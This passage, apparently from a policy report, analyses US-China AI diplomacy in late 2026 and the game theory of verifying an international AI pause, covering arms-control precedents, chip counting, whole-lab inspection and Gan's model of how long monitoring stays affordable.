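By 17 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen two days later, the day the American rule on renting computing power abroad took effect. China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected to the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

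The official Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on both countries to communicate more about safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account mentions no guardrails or separate session of the dialogue, although The Korea Times had expected the presidents' meeting to serve as the November round. In a speech the same day, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

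On 20 November, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but he did not explain what they would be. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Bessent then told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

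### Did any of it touch the lead?

None of these agreements requires the United States to train models more slowly, admit inspectors or share its technology. An incident alert could reveal something about the system that failed, but each government can decide what to send. The military understanding would slow both sides in a crisis if they honoured it. It might disadvantage China more, since Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. The November rule on rented computing power is more likely to affect the lead, and the United States adopted it alone to hold China back.

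MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should stay modest. They want experts from both countries to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, with neither side making its actions conditional on the other's. This can work for any measure that a country would find worthwhile even if it acted alone. If a country loses 30 units by adopting a safety test and gains 40, it should adopt the test whatever its rival does.

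Limits on training are harder to agree on than exchanges of methods. Suppose a limit sets back the country that adopts it by 30 points, but makes both countries safer by an amount worth 25 points to each. If both countries adopt limits, each gains 20 points overall. If only one does, it loses 5 and its rival gains 25. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an exchange of methods would leave both countries racing. To stop, they would need the kind of conditional bargain that MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid for now, in which each country limits its training only if the other does. That might be possible after several years of simpler contacts had built some trust.

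Besides concern about the lead, weak institutions may help explain why the talks have produced so little. Asia Society argues that neither government has an agency with both the technical expertise and the authority to carry out an agreement. CAISI can test American models but cannot block their release, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. China also lacks an evaluator with clear authority. As a result, even if both presidents wanted limits on training, they would currently struggle to implement them.

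Neither side has given up on a broader bargain. On 1 December, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, denied that the United States was trying to strangle China and said it was open to a deal. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also reports that he insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific. Colby was talking about the region as a whole, not AI in particular. If Washington applies the same standard to AI, it could accept a treaty that slowed both countries and kept the United States ahead, but not one that made them equal.

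## What verification reveals to a rival

A treaty that kept the United States ahead would still need inspectors, and Chinese inspectors could take home some of the knowledge behind the American lead. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this kind of exposure is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. A state could end its rival's fear of cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, so that fear can't be the whole explanation for why arms control is rare. States usually refuse such access because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. An agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected side. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

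### How much detection a deal needs

In their model, one state could arm in secret, and a rival watches it. The two bargain over benefits worth 1 in each period. The rival can respond to arming, or to expected arming, with war, sanctions or an arms race, all of which are costly. Under a deal, the watched state doesn't arm, and the rival gives it a larger share of the benefits in return.

If the rival relies on its own satellites and spies, without inspectors, a deal is possible when

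*d*[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ *d*λ*G* − *c*

As before, *d* is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. One period of secret arming costs *c* and has a chance λ of succeeding. The chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded is τ. The surplus, *S*, is how much more the two sides get in total from the deal than they would if it collapsed. *G* is how much better the watched state would do with its new weapons than if the rival caught it and ended the deal.

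The right side of the inequality is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming minus its cost. The left side is the expected punishment. The rival can offer up to *S* as a reward for compliance, and withdraws it if it learns that the other side has armed or tried to. It learns this if the arming succeeds, since new weapons give a state leverage only when others know about them, or if it detects an unfinished attempt. The term in brackets is the sum of these two probabilities.

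Suppose *d* is 0.9, λ is 0.2, *c* is 0.1, *S* is 1 and *G* is 3. The temptation is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 − 0.1, or 0.44. If the rival has a 10% chance of detecting an attempt, the expected punishment is 0.9 × 0.28, or 0.252, so the deal fails. At a 50% chance, the punishment rises to 0.54 and the deal holds. The break-even point is about 36%, so the deal can hold even when detection is far from certain.

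Coe and Vaynman conclude that close enough monitoring would always make a deal possible if it had no effect on the balance of power. This conclusion depends on their assumption that a cheater can achieve little in a single period. If *G* were 6 in the example, the temptation to cheat would be 0.98, which would exceed the punishment of 0.9 even if detection were certain. The assumption would be less plausible for AI if a secret advance could benefit the cheater within weeks.

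### When inspections undo the deal

A state can raise τ by admitting inspectors. What they learn may also improve the rival's prospects in a conflict and worsen those of the inspected state. An agreement with inspections therefore has to meet the condition above, with its terms adjusted for these changes, and a further one:

1 + *dX* − *c* + *d*[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − *d*)

Here *X* is what the rival could expect from a conflict after its inspectors have seen everything the deal allows. *N* is what the inspected state could expect once it had new weapons, and *V* is what it would get if the deal collapsed before it had any. The right side is the total value of the disputed benefits over all future periods, which is 10 when *d* is 0.9. The left side adds the current period's benefits to what each party could get by abandoning the deal, the rival by exploiting what it had learned and the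 inspected state by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm. If the left side is larger than the right, no division of the benefits will keep both parties in the deal.

To continue the example, suppose that without a deal the two sides race. The race destroys 1 and leaves the rival with 7 and the watched state with 2. If the watched state had new weapons, it would get 5.

| | No inspectors | Limited inspections | Unlimited access |
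|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Rival's payoff from conflict | 7 | 7.4 | 8 |
| Watched state's payoff from conflict | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Punishment / temptation | 0.252 / 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.512 | 0.828 / 0.62 |
| Value of abandoning the deal (limit 10) | does not apply | 9.9 | 10.44 |
| Is a deal possible? | No | Yes | No |

With unlimited access, inspectors would catch nearly all cheating, but the deal would fail because the rival would gain too much from exploiting that access. In this example, inspections can raise the rival's conflict payoff from 7 to about 7.5 at most.

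A state may also refuse inspectors when it has no secret weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman prove in an appendix that, without a deal, the watched state stays closed even though its rival already knows it is arming. It stays closed to protect its prospects in a conflict. So if Washington or Beijing turned down AI inspections, that would be only weak evidence that it planned to cheat.

### Three arms races

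After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence couldn't confirm the suspension from outside the country. It had missed much of the nuclear programme before the war and learned about most of the biological programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

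Inspectors could have settled whether Iraq was hiding weapons, but the CIA had infiltrated their teams while helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam. The office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such sites. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

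This is strong evidence because captured recordings of Saddam's meetings show what his officials feared in private. Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that the war would not have happened without the trade-off. That claim assumes Washington wanted Saddam gone mainly because of the weapons.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies could hardly miss it. The same governments never agreed on limits for armies or air forces, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections, which had worked in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. Britain refused because inspections would have shown how few weapons it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's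 promise to defend it.

A 1951 CIA report recommended restricting inspections to protect American secrets, although it saw no other way to be sure of Soviet compliance. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower access. Inspectors monitored a missile factory with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type, but not how the permitted ones worked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes another device used under the treaty, which told missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI model is dangerous.

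Soviet leaders dropped their objections to inspections partly because they decided that their generals had been hiding waste and incompetence, not military strength. The trade-off between verification and secrecy can look worse than it is if the people assessing it have something else to protect. AI companies, for example, have commercial reasons to exaggerate how much inspections would harm their country.

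According to Coe and Vaynman, these three arms races account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures how much arming was at stake, but not how often the trade-off prevented an agreement. Rivals can also fail to agree because they dislike how a deal would divide the gains.

### Technologies with civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make the trade-off severe. They classify 24 kinds of military technology by distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, determines how much else inspectors might see.

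| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements face few technical obstacles | Warships: states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, spacecraft since 1970: almost no agreements |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also produce material for bombs, so only inspectors can tell what it is doing. Governments let them in because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. Arms control is harder for spacecraft. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and satellites now serve many military and commercial purposes. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons.

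Vaynman and Volpe partly disagree with Coe and Vaynman about why a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964 while an agreement to limit them succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, but American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to a change in the missiles, which moved into underground silos and no longer resembled civilian space rockets. If they are right, changing how states deploy a technology can help arms control as much as improving surveillance.

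Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be widely used, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and think that controls on military AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They suggest regulating how states use AI instead. An agreement on training could avoid part of this problem by limiting military and civilian models alike. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, a ban on making any motor vehicles, which would have been easy to check but might have done too much harm to the civilian economy. A cap on the largest training runs would do less economic harm, because people could keep using existing models. Inspectors would still have to tell training from ordinary use, though, in data centres that may also do confidential work for businesses or the armed forces.

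### What each method shows

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal verification scheme as one that would prove a state is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. Existing methods differ greatly in how close they come to this ideal.

Counting chips reveals the least about how a laboratory builds its models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments would declare their data centres and register the chips inside. Inspectors would check a sample against the register and install cameras to confirm that no chips leave. A rival would learn the size, equipment and exact location of each site, which could help it plan sabotage.

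Much of what a chip count would reveal is already public. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. The estimates attribute another 1.1 million only to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Washington would therefore probably learn more about Chinese compute from a count than Beijing would learn about American compute.

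Checking training records shows what the chips have been doing. A laboratory logs its work, and inspectors repeat a sample of it in a data centre that both governments trust. If the results match, the inspectors can add up the confirmed work and see how much chip time is unaccounted for. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 7 million of them, 200,000 remain. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second, that is about 3 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of what the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier would need.

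Repeating the work requires the laboratory's code, and sometimes its model weights. Scher and Thiergart think governments might come to guard these as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. The trusted data centre is supposed to report only whether the records are accurate, but it would have to be secure against both governments. A leak would also be permanent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that anyone with access to model weights can copy them without the physical limits that apply to nuclear material.

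Inspectors can learn something about how chips are used without reading any code. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still run a model that answers users' written questions, but it couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would check the network equipment and leave cameras behind. The limits on connections could hamper permitted work with images and video, and they might become less useful if training methods change. Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort is to switch chips off and verify that they stay off. This would reveal almost nothing, but it would make expensive hardware useless.

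Validating evaluations of a finished model reveals what it can do. The inspectors must know that they are testing the real model, and its owner must know that they can't copy it. Some chips have a protected mode that runs only software both sides have approved and hides the data from both. The results are sensitive, because a rival that sees a high score on a hacking test knows what to expect. The tests can be sensitive too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons may contain national security information.

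### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose going much further, with what they call whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, and AI programs would help them search this material. They could also question employees and visit data centres, but could not change anything. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record much of what their employees do on their computers.

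Inspecting how a company uses its chips could verify compliance with rules that counting chips can't. Inspectors could see whether the company was using AI to automate its own research, or which skills it was training a model to improve. They would also see nearly everything a competitor would want to know.

Choussat and Khoja reply that states can steal these secrets anyway. Employees change jobs, publish their research and discuss breakthroughs on company-wide channels, and foreign governments can bribe staff or break into networks. This is a good reason to give less weight to what inspections would reveal, but not to ignore it. An inspector would have legal and continuous access to complete records, including those of failed experiments and unreleased models, whereas a spy gets fragments, often late, and may misunderstand them.

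Choussat and Khoja also point out that American and Russian inspectors entered each other's bases for decades to count nuclear warheads. They did this without seeing how to build the warheads, whereas inspecting an entire AI lab would be closer to handing over the designs.

### Why leaks cost the leader more

Suppose China's catch-up time is eight months, three of which it would spend rediscovering methods that American laboratories already use. If its inspectors brought those methods home, its catch-up time would fall to five months. American inspectors in China would mostly see methods that their own companies already had. If they learned enough to add half a month to China's catch-up time, it would be five and a half months, so an exchange on equal terms would still cut it by two and a half months.

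Leaks also worsen Grieco's relative-gains problem. In the earlier pact, the leader gained 2 and the follower 5, so the leader signed if its sensitivity to the gap, *k*, was below 2/3. If leaks raise the follower's gain to 6, the pact is worth 2 − 4*k* to the leader, which then signs only if *k* is below 1/2.

Some leaks could favour the leader. Chinese laboratories have had to do more with fewer chips, and efficient methods are most useful to whoever has the most compute. If American laboratories had ten times as much compute as Chinese ones and adopted a Chinese method that saved a fifth of it, they would free up twice as much compute as the Chinese laboratories have.

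While a treaty holds, stolen methods are of limited use to China, because inspectors would notice if it applied them in a forbidden training run. They become valuable if the treaty collapses. In Coe and Vaynman's model, stolen methods raise *X*, the rival's payoff from conflict after inspections. Whole-lab inspection would therefore make it harder for China to cheat but more attractive for it to leave openly. An American president who expected the treaty to last could accept this tradeoff more easily than one who expected it to fail within a year.

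Inspectors from a neutral body could reduce the leaks by reporting only whether a state had complied. Both governments would have to trust that body, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspections in Iraq gives them reason not to. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that an AI system could read a laboratory's code and report only violations. Each side would then have to trust that the system was competent and that nobody had tampered with it.

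### What could start now

Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of development. But they also found that physical access can often replace missing technology, and they assumed that governments strongly wanted to cooperate. Their view is therefore closer than it first appears to that of Choussat and Khoja, who write that a slowdown needs no new technology. On either view, the leader must choose between revealing a great deal now and waiting for tools that would reveal less.

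Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set up chip registers and physical counts within a year, and limit the connections between chips with small changes to existing equipment. According to Scher, whistleblower programmes and interviews with researchers are also ready, as are resident inspectors, which American nuclear power plants have had since 1978. A company could instead keep records and hand over selected ones on request, which would reveal less but also prove less.

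The methods that protect secrets best are the least developed. A data centre that both governments trust would require new hardware or very strict security. The protected mode on today's chips may not withstand a determined state. Scher and Thiergart also described a tamper-proof unit that would sit beside each AI chip and check its work without revealing it. In November 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one in less than two years, but in June 2026 Scher still listed checks on how chips are used among the methods that need substantial research.

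Some of that research could be done jointly. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the locks made both countries safer and were simple enough to describe without revealing how American weapons worked. They think verification tools may also suit cooperation between rivals, though each side would have to check shared equipment for backdoors. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on the subject together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks. The United States could support such work before deciding whether to sign a treaty, since better tools would reduce what it had to reveal if it signed.

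## How a small lead shortens the time to respond

Better tools would let inspectors reveal less, but inspectors also have to find cheating while the other side can still respond. The United States has judged nuclear treaties partly by this standard. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, Washington has considered a treaty verifiable if it expected to detect any militarily significant violation in time to counter it.

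The response window is the time the other side has to respond effectively to a breakout. Nobody has measured it for AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how long a state would need to build secret chip factories or data centres as an open research question.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long the window would be if both countries paused AI development and how it would change during the pause. The paper then compares the monitoring that the window requires with what each government would be willing to pay. In the main example, both sides can keep a pause going for about 19 months. After that, it becomes too expensive to police, even though the capability gap has not narrowed.

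### Why a six-month lag can take a year to close

Suppose the leader stops advancing and the follower carries on. Each month, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap, *G*. The gap therefore shrinks at a rate of *a* + δ*G* per month.

To find out when the gap reaches zero, add *a*/δ to it. The sum, *G* + *a*/δ, shrinks at the constant rate δ, because δ(*G* + *a*/δ) equals *a* + δ*G*. If the gap starts at *G*₀, the sum starts at *G*₀ + *a*/δ, and it has fallen to *a*/δ when the follower draws level. Dividing the first value by the second gives 1 + *u*, where *u* = δ*G*₀/*a* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. A quantity that shrinks at rate δ takes ln(1 + *u*)/δ months to fall by that factor, so the catch-up time is

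*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ

If the gap is 100 points and the calendar lag is six months, a follower that has been keeping pace covers about 16.6 points a month. If diffusion supplies 13.2 of these (δ = 0.132) and the follower's own research supplies 3.4 (*u* = 3.4), the time to close the gap, *T*, is 12 months. The follower closes 69 points in the first six months. By then diffusion brings in only about four points a month, because there is less left to copy, so the last 31 points take another six months.

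Gan took the 12-month assumption from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI development. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, since much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered. Gan uses these estimates to infer how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. If catching up takes 12 months, a four-month lag implies that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress, a six-month lag implies 80%, and an eight-month lag implies 58%.

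These shares may be too high, since Chan credits Chinese laboratories with real advances of their own. If diffusion accounted for 40% of China's progress, a six-month lag would give the United States less than eight months.

A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the example, that is 3.4 points a month, about a fifth of the leader's former speed. At exactly that speed, the leader would stay ahead, but the gap would shrink towards zero and leave it almost no time to respond.

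For the rest of the analysis, Gan uses a fuller model in which better AI speeds up research and compute doubles every six months. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts in every field. Members of the AI Futures Project give median estimates between 2027 and 2030 for the starting point. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from the start to the end. Diffusion here closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

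The leader could also pause alone for up to 12 months before the follower overtook it. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and works on safety, the risk falls to 29%, and if both pause it falls to 27%. An agreement therefore adds little in the first year, but it allows a longer pause, which reduces the risk to 7% after 24 months.

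Those figures hold only if the first country to build expert-level AI also ends the danger from the other's programme. If it doesn't, a 24-month mutual pause still leaves a 79% risk. The starting level of risk comes from a figure the AI Futures Project offered only as an example.

### The price of deterrence

Gan assigns each government a value of 1 for survival and 4 for sole strategic control. Each country gets half the value of control unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. A country that successfully breaks out gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2. The same method gives each country 1.0 if both race, and gives 0.6 to a country that waits while its rival advances.

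| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race. Under an agreement, both pay for inspectors at the start. If the inspectors detect a breakout by one country within the response window, the other restarts its own programme and each gets a payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the other country gets a higher payoff from racing than from waiting.

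Let *q* be the chance that inspectors discover a breakout in time. Cheating is worth 1.0 if they do and 3.2 if they don't, so its average value is 3.2 − 2.2*q*. Compliance, worth 2.5, is at least as good if *q* is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. As in Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors can deter cheating without being close to certain of catching it.

A shorter window means inspectors must work faster to have a 32% chance of discovering a breakout within it. If they discover breakouts at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance of a discovery within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which equals 32% when *mw* is 0.383. A 12-month window requires an *m* of 0.032, so inspectors could take about 31 months on average to discover a breakout. With a six-month window, they would have to be twice as fast.

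Monitoring at intensity *m* costs each country 27*m*. The agreement is worth 2.5 and a race is worth 1.0, so neither government will accept a monitoring cost above 1.5, which limits *m* to 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives Gan's critical window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, inspections strong enough to deter cheating cost more than the 1.5 gained by avoiding a race. If it is longer, both governments can do better by signing and complying than by racing, but they will still race if each expects the other to.

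### Why the agreement expires

During the pause, neither country trains stronger models, but both keep installing chips. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more compute to close the same gap. Gan assumes that research runs twice as fast with four times the compute. As the follower's compute quadruples each year, the potential speed of its own research doubles, but diffusion does not speed up.

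In the simple formula, doubling *a* reduces *u* from 3.9 to 1.95 and the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2. After another year, the catch-up time is about 5.1 months. The fuller model gives 8.61 and 5.74 months for the same two catch-up times.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of monitoring to each side | What remains of the 2.5 | Better than a race (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
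| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither government would want to pay for them. A government that watched only the capability gap would have no warning of this, because the gap is the same in month 19 as on the first day. A fixed inspection standard can also become too weak without changing. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a breakout are quick enough at the start, but a year later the follower could catch up before they discovered it.

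Faster growth in compute shortens the time for which both sides would keep the agreement. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, that time would end at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, reaches a more alarming conclusion about Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a long pause between the United States and China. Under that plan, world compute grows about a hundredfold in the first three years. The paper cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would make it about 25 times as fast. If the deal collapsed after three years, an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks, and inspectors who needed several days to discover it might be too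 late.

In Gan's model, compute grows at a similar pace, 64-fold in three years, but the extra compute helps research much less. By the model's formulas, a country that broke out three years into a pause would need about three and a half months, rather than 18, to get from automated software engineering to expert-level AI. The difference between two weeks and three and a half months depends largely on how much additional chips speed up AI research done by AI, which nobody knows. The AI Futures Project warns that compute left idle under an agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended.

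Forethought instead suggests stopping compute growth and letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model, a follower whose compute did not grow would take just as long to catch up at the end of a pause as at the beginning. Better methods could still shorten that time, because they let a cheater do more with the same chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that limits on compute alone probably would not slow the discovery of such methods much. This is a reason to restrict research as well as chips, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes.

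### Making the agreement last longer

The cost of monitoring has the largest effect of the terms governments could negotiate. If it halves, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and the agreement holds until month 31.8. After that, less than five months of Gan's 36-month pause remain, so the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up. If the cost doubles, the critical window rises to 13.79 months. That is longer than the window on the first day, so no agreement can begin.

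The leader also loses time if it is slow to restart. A one-month delay between the discovery and the response moves the end of the agreement from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. A government that kept its research teams together and its data centres ready would therefore extend the agreement by several months.

Gan also considers a term requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In the simulation, this lowers the risk of a 36-month mutual pause by 32%. Applying the same percentage to the game reduces the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less attractive and more monitoring becomes worthwhile for both sides, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The benefit disappears if checking the safety work raises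 the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

The extension of more than six months depends on applying a percentage from one calculation to a different starting number. In the simulation, the risk falls from 2.3% to 1.6%, a drop of 0.7 percentage points. Gan finds that each percentage point of reduction adds about two months, so this drop would extend the agreement by about a month and a half.

Scheduling a shorter pause may be a better remedy. The follower can succeed only if it catches up before the leader restarts. If the two countries agreed to a 25-month pause, a follower that began cheating in month 19 would have six months left but need almost seven to catch up. If it began earlier, its catch-up time would be longer than the critical window, so both governments could still monitor closely enough to deter it. On Gan's numbers, a pause of up to about 25 months would therefore hold throughout,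 provided the shorter pause left the payoffs unchanged. It would also remove much of the risk, since the 24-month pause reduces it to 7% if the first arrival ends the danger.

A fixed end date helps with another weakness in the game. Gan examines each review date separately and assumes cooperation is always worth 2.5. But governments that foresaw a collapse in month 19 of a 36-month pause would expect less from the agreement in month 12, and might abandon it then.

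### Closer rivals

If the follower has more compute, more of its progress comes from its own research, which does not fade as the gap closes. In every row of the table below, the follower is six months behind when the pause begins, and its research speed is a fraction of the leader's at the same level of capability.

| Progress from diffusion | Speed of follower's own research | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Agreement lasts until month |
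|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| None | 0.71 (half the leader's compute) | 6.0 | Cannot start |
| None | 1.00 (equal compute) | 4.4 | Cannot start |

The last follower can repeat the leader's work in less time than its six-month lag because it has more chips than the leader had at the time. The agreement would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which would mean a loss of 2.3 for each side, compared with a gain of 1.5.

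If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months, shorter than the 4.4 months the follower needs, so both governments could sign this agreement. But Gan's formula implies that the window would fall below 3.45 months after about five months. An agreement between such close rivals would therefore have to be brief, or the cost of monitoring would have to keep falling.

The main example may give China too little compute. Gan's numbers imply that the follower's own research runs only as fast as it would with 1.7% of the leader's compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2 Thinking took about 6% as much training compute as GPT-5. If Chinese laboratories had 6% of American research compute and used it equally well, their own research would run at a quarter of the American speed. That is close to the table's second row, where the agreement lasts eight months. One pair of models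 is weak evidence about total research compute, but the comparison suggests that 19 months is optimistic. By the same reasoning, a treaty that gave China more chips in exchange for restraint would not last as long.

A longer calendar lag can make up for a smaller advantage in compute. At the baseline cost, and without diffusion, an agreement can start if the follower has a quarter of the leader's compute and is at least 4.9 months behind. The minimum lag rises to 7.3 months if the follower has half the leader's compute, and to 11.6 months if it has equal compute. China's present lag of six to nine months would be enough with a quarter of the leader's compute, might be enough with half, and would be too short with equal compute.

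If the two countries were equal in capability as well, any secret advance would put the cheater ahead at once. No amount of monitoring could deter a breakout if being slightly ahead were decisive. Gan therefore asks how large a lead the cheater would need. Suppose a breakout is decisive once it has covered as much ground as a full-speed programme covers in its first *L* months. A cheater that starts *t* months into the pause reaches that point in

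*w* = 12 log₂[1 + (2^(*L*/12) − 1) × 2^(−*t*/12)]

months. On the first day, *w* equals *L*. If *L* is 12, the window falls to 7.02 months after a year, and the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If *L* is 9, it lasts until month 5.7, and if *L* is 6, it cannot start. If only the full 18 months of progress would be decisive, it lasts until month 22.8, longer than in the main example with its six-month lag. Parity therefore rules out an agreement only if a fairly small lead gives one country power over the other. As the earlier discussion of decisive leads showed, a few months' advantage may not be enough to overcome nuclear deterrence.

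### A longer lead or a larger prize

In the main example, each country gets half of the strategic control at stake in a race. A leader with a head start could reasonably expect more. If its share rises from 50% to 55%, the agreement ends in month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. At 60%, it ends in month 2.9.

A small lead raises the critical window from 6.89 to 8.94 months because of how it affects the follower. With a 45% share, the follower values the agreement at 2.32 and a race at 0.88, so it gains 1.44 from cooperation instead of 1.5. A successful breakout would still bring it 3.2, so inspectors need a 38% chance of discovering cheating in time, up from 32%. The follower will also give up slightly less to have inspectors.

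A longer lead in time therefore helps an agreement, because the follower needs longer to catch up, while a larger expected prize for the leader hurts it. A real lead would probably have both effects. Gan does not connect them, so we can't tell from the model whether the large American lead that Anthropic recommends would make an agreement easier to keep.

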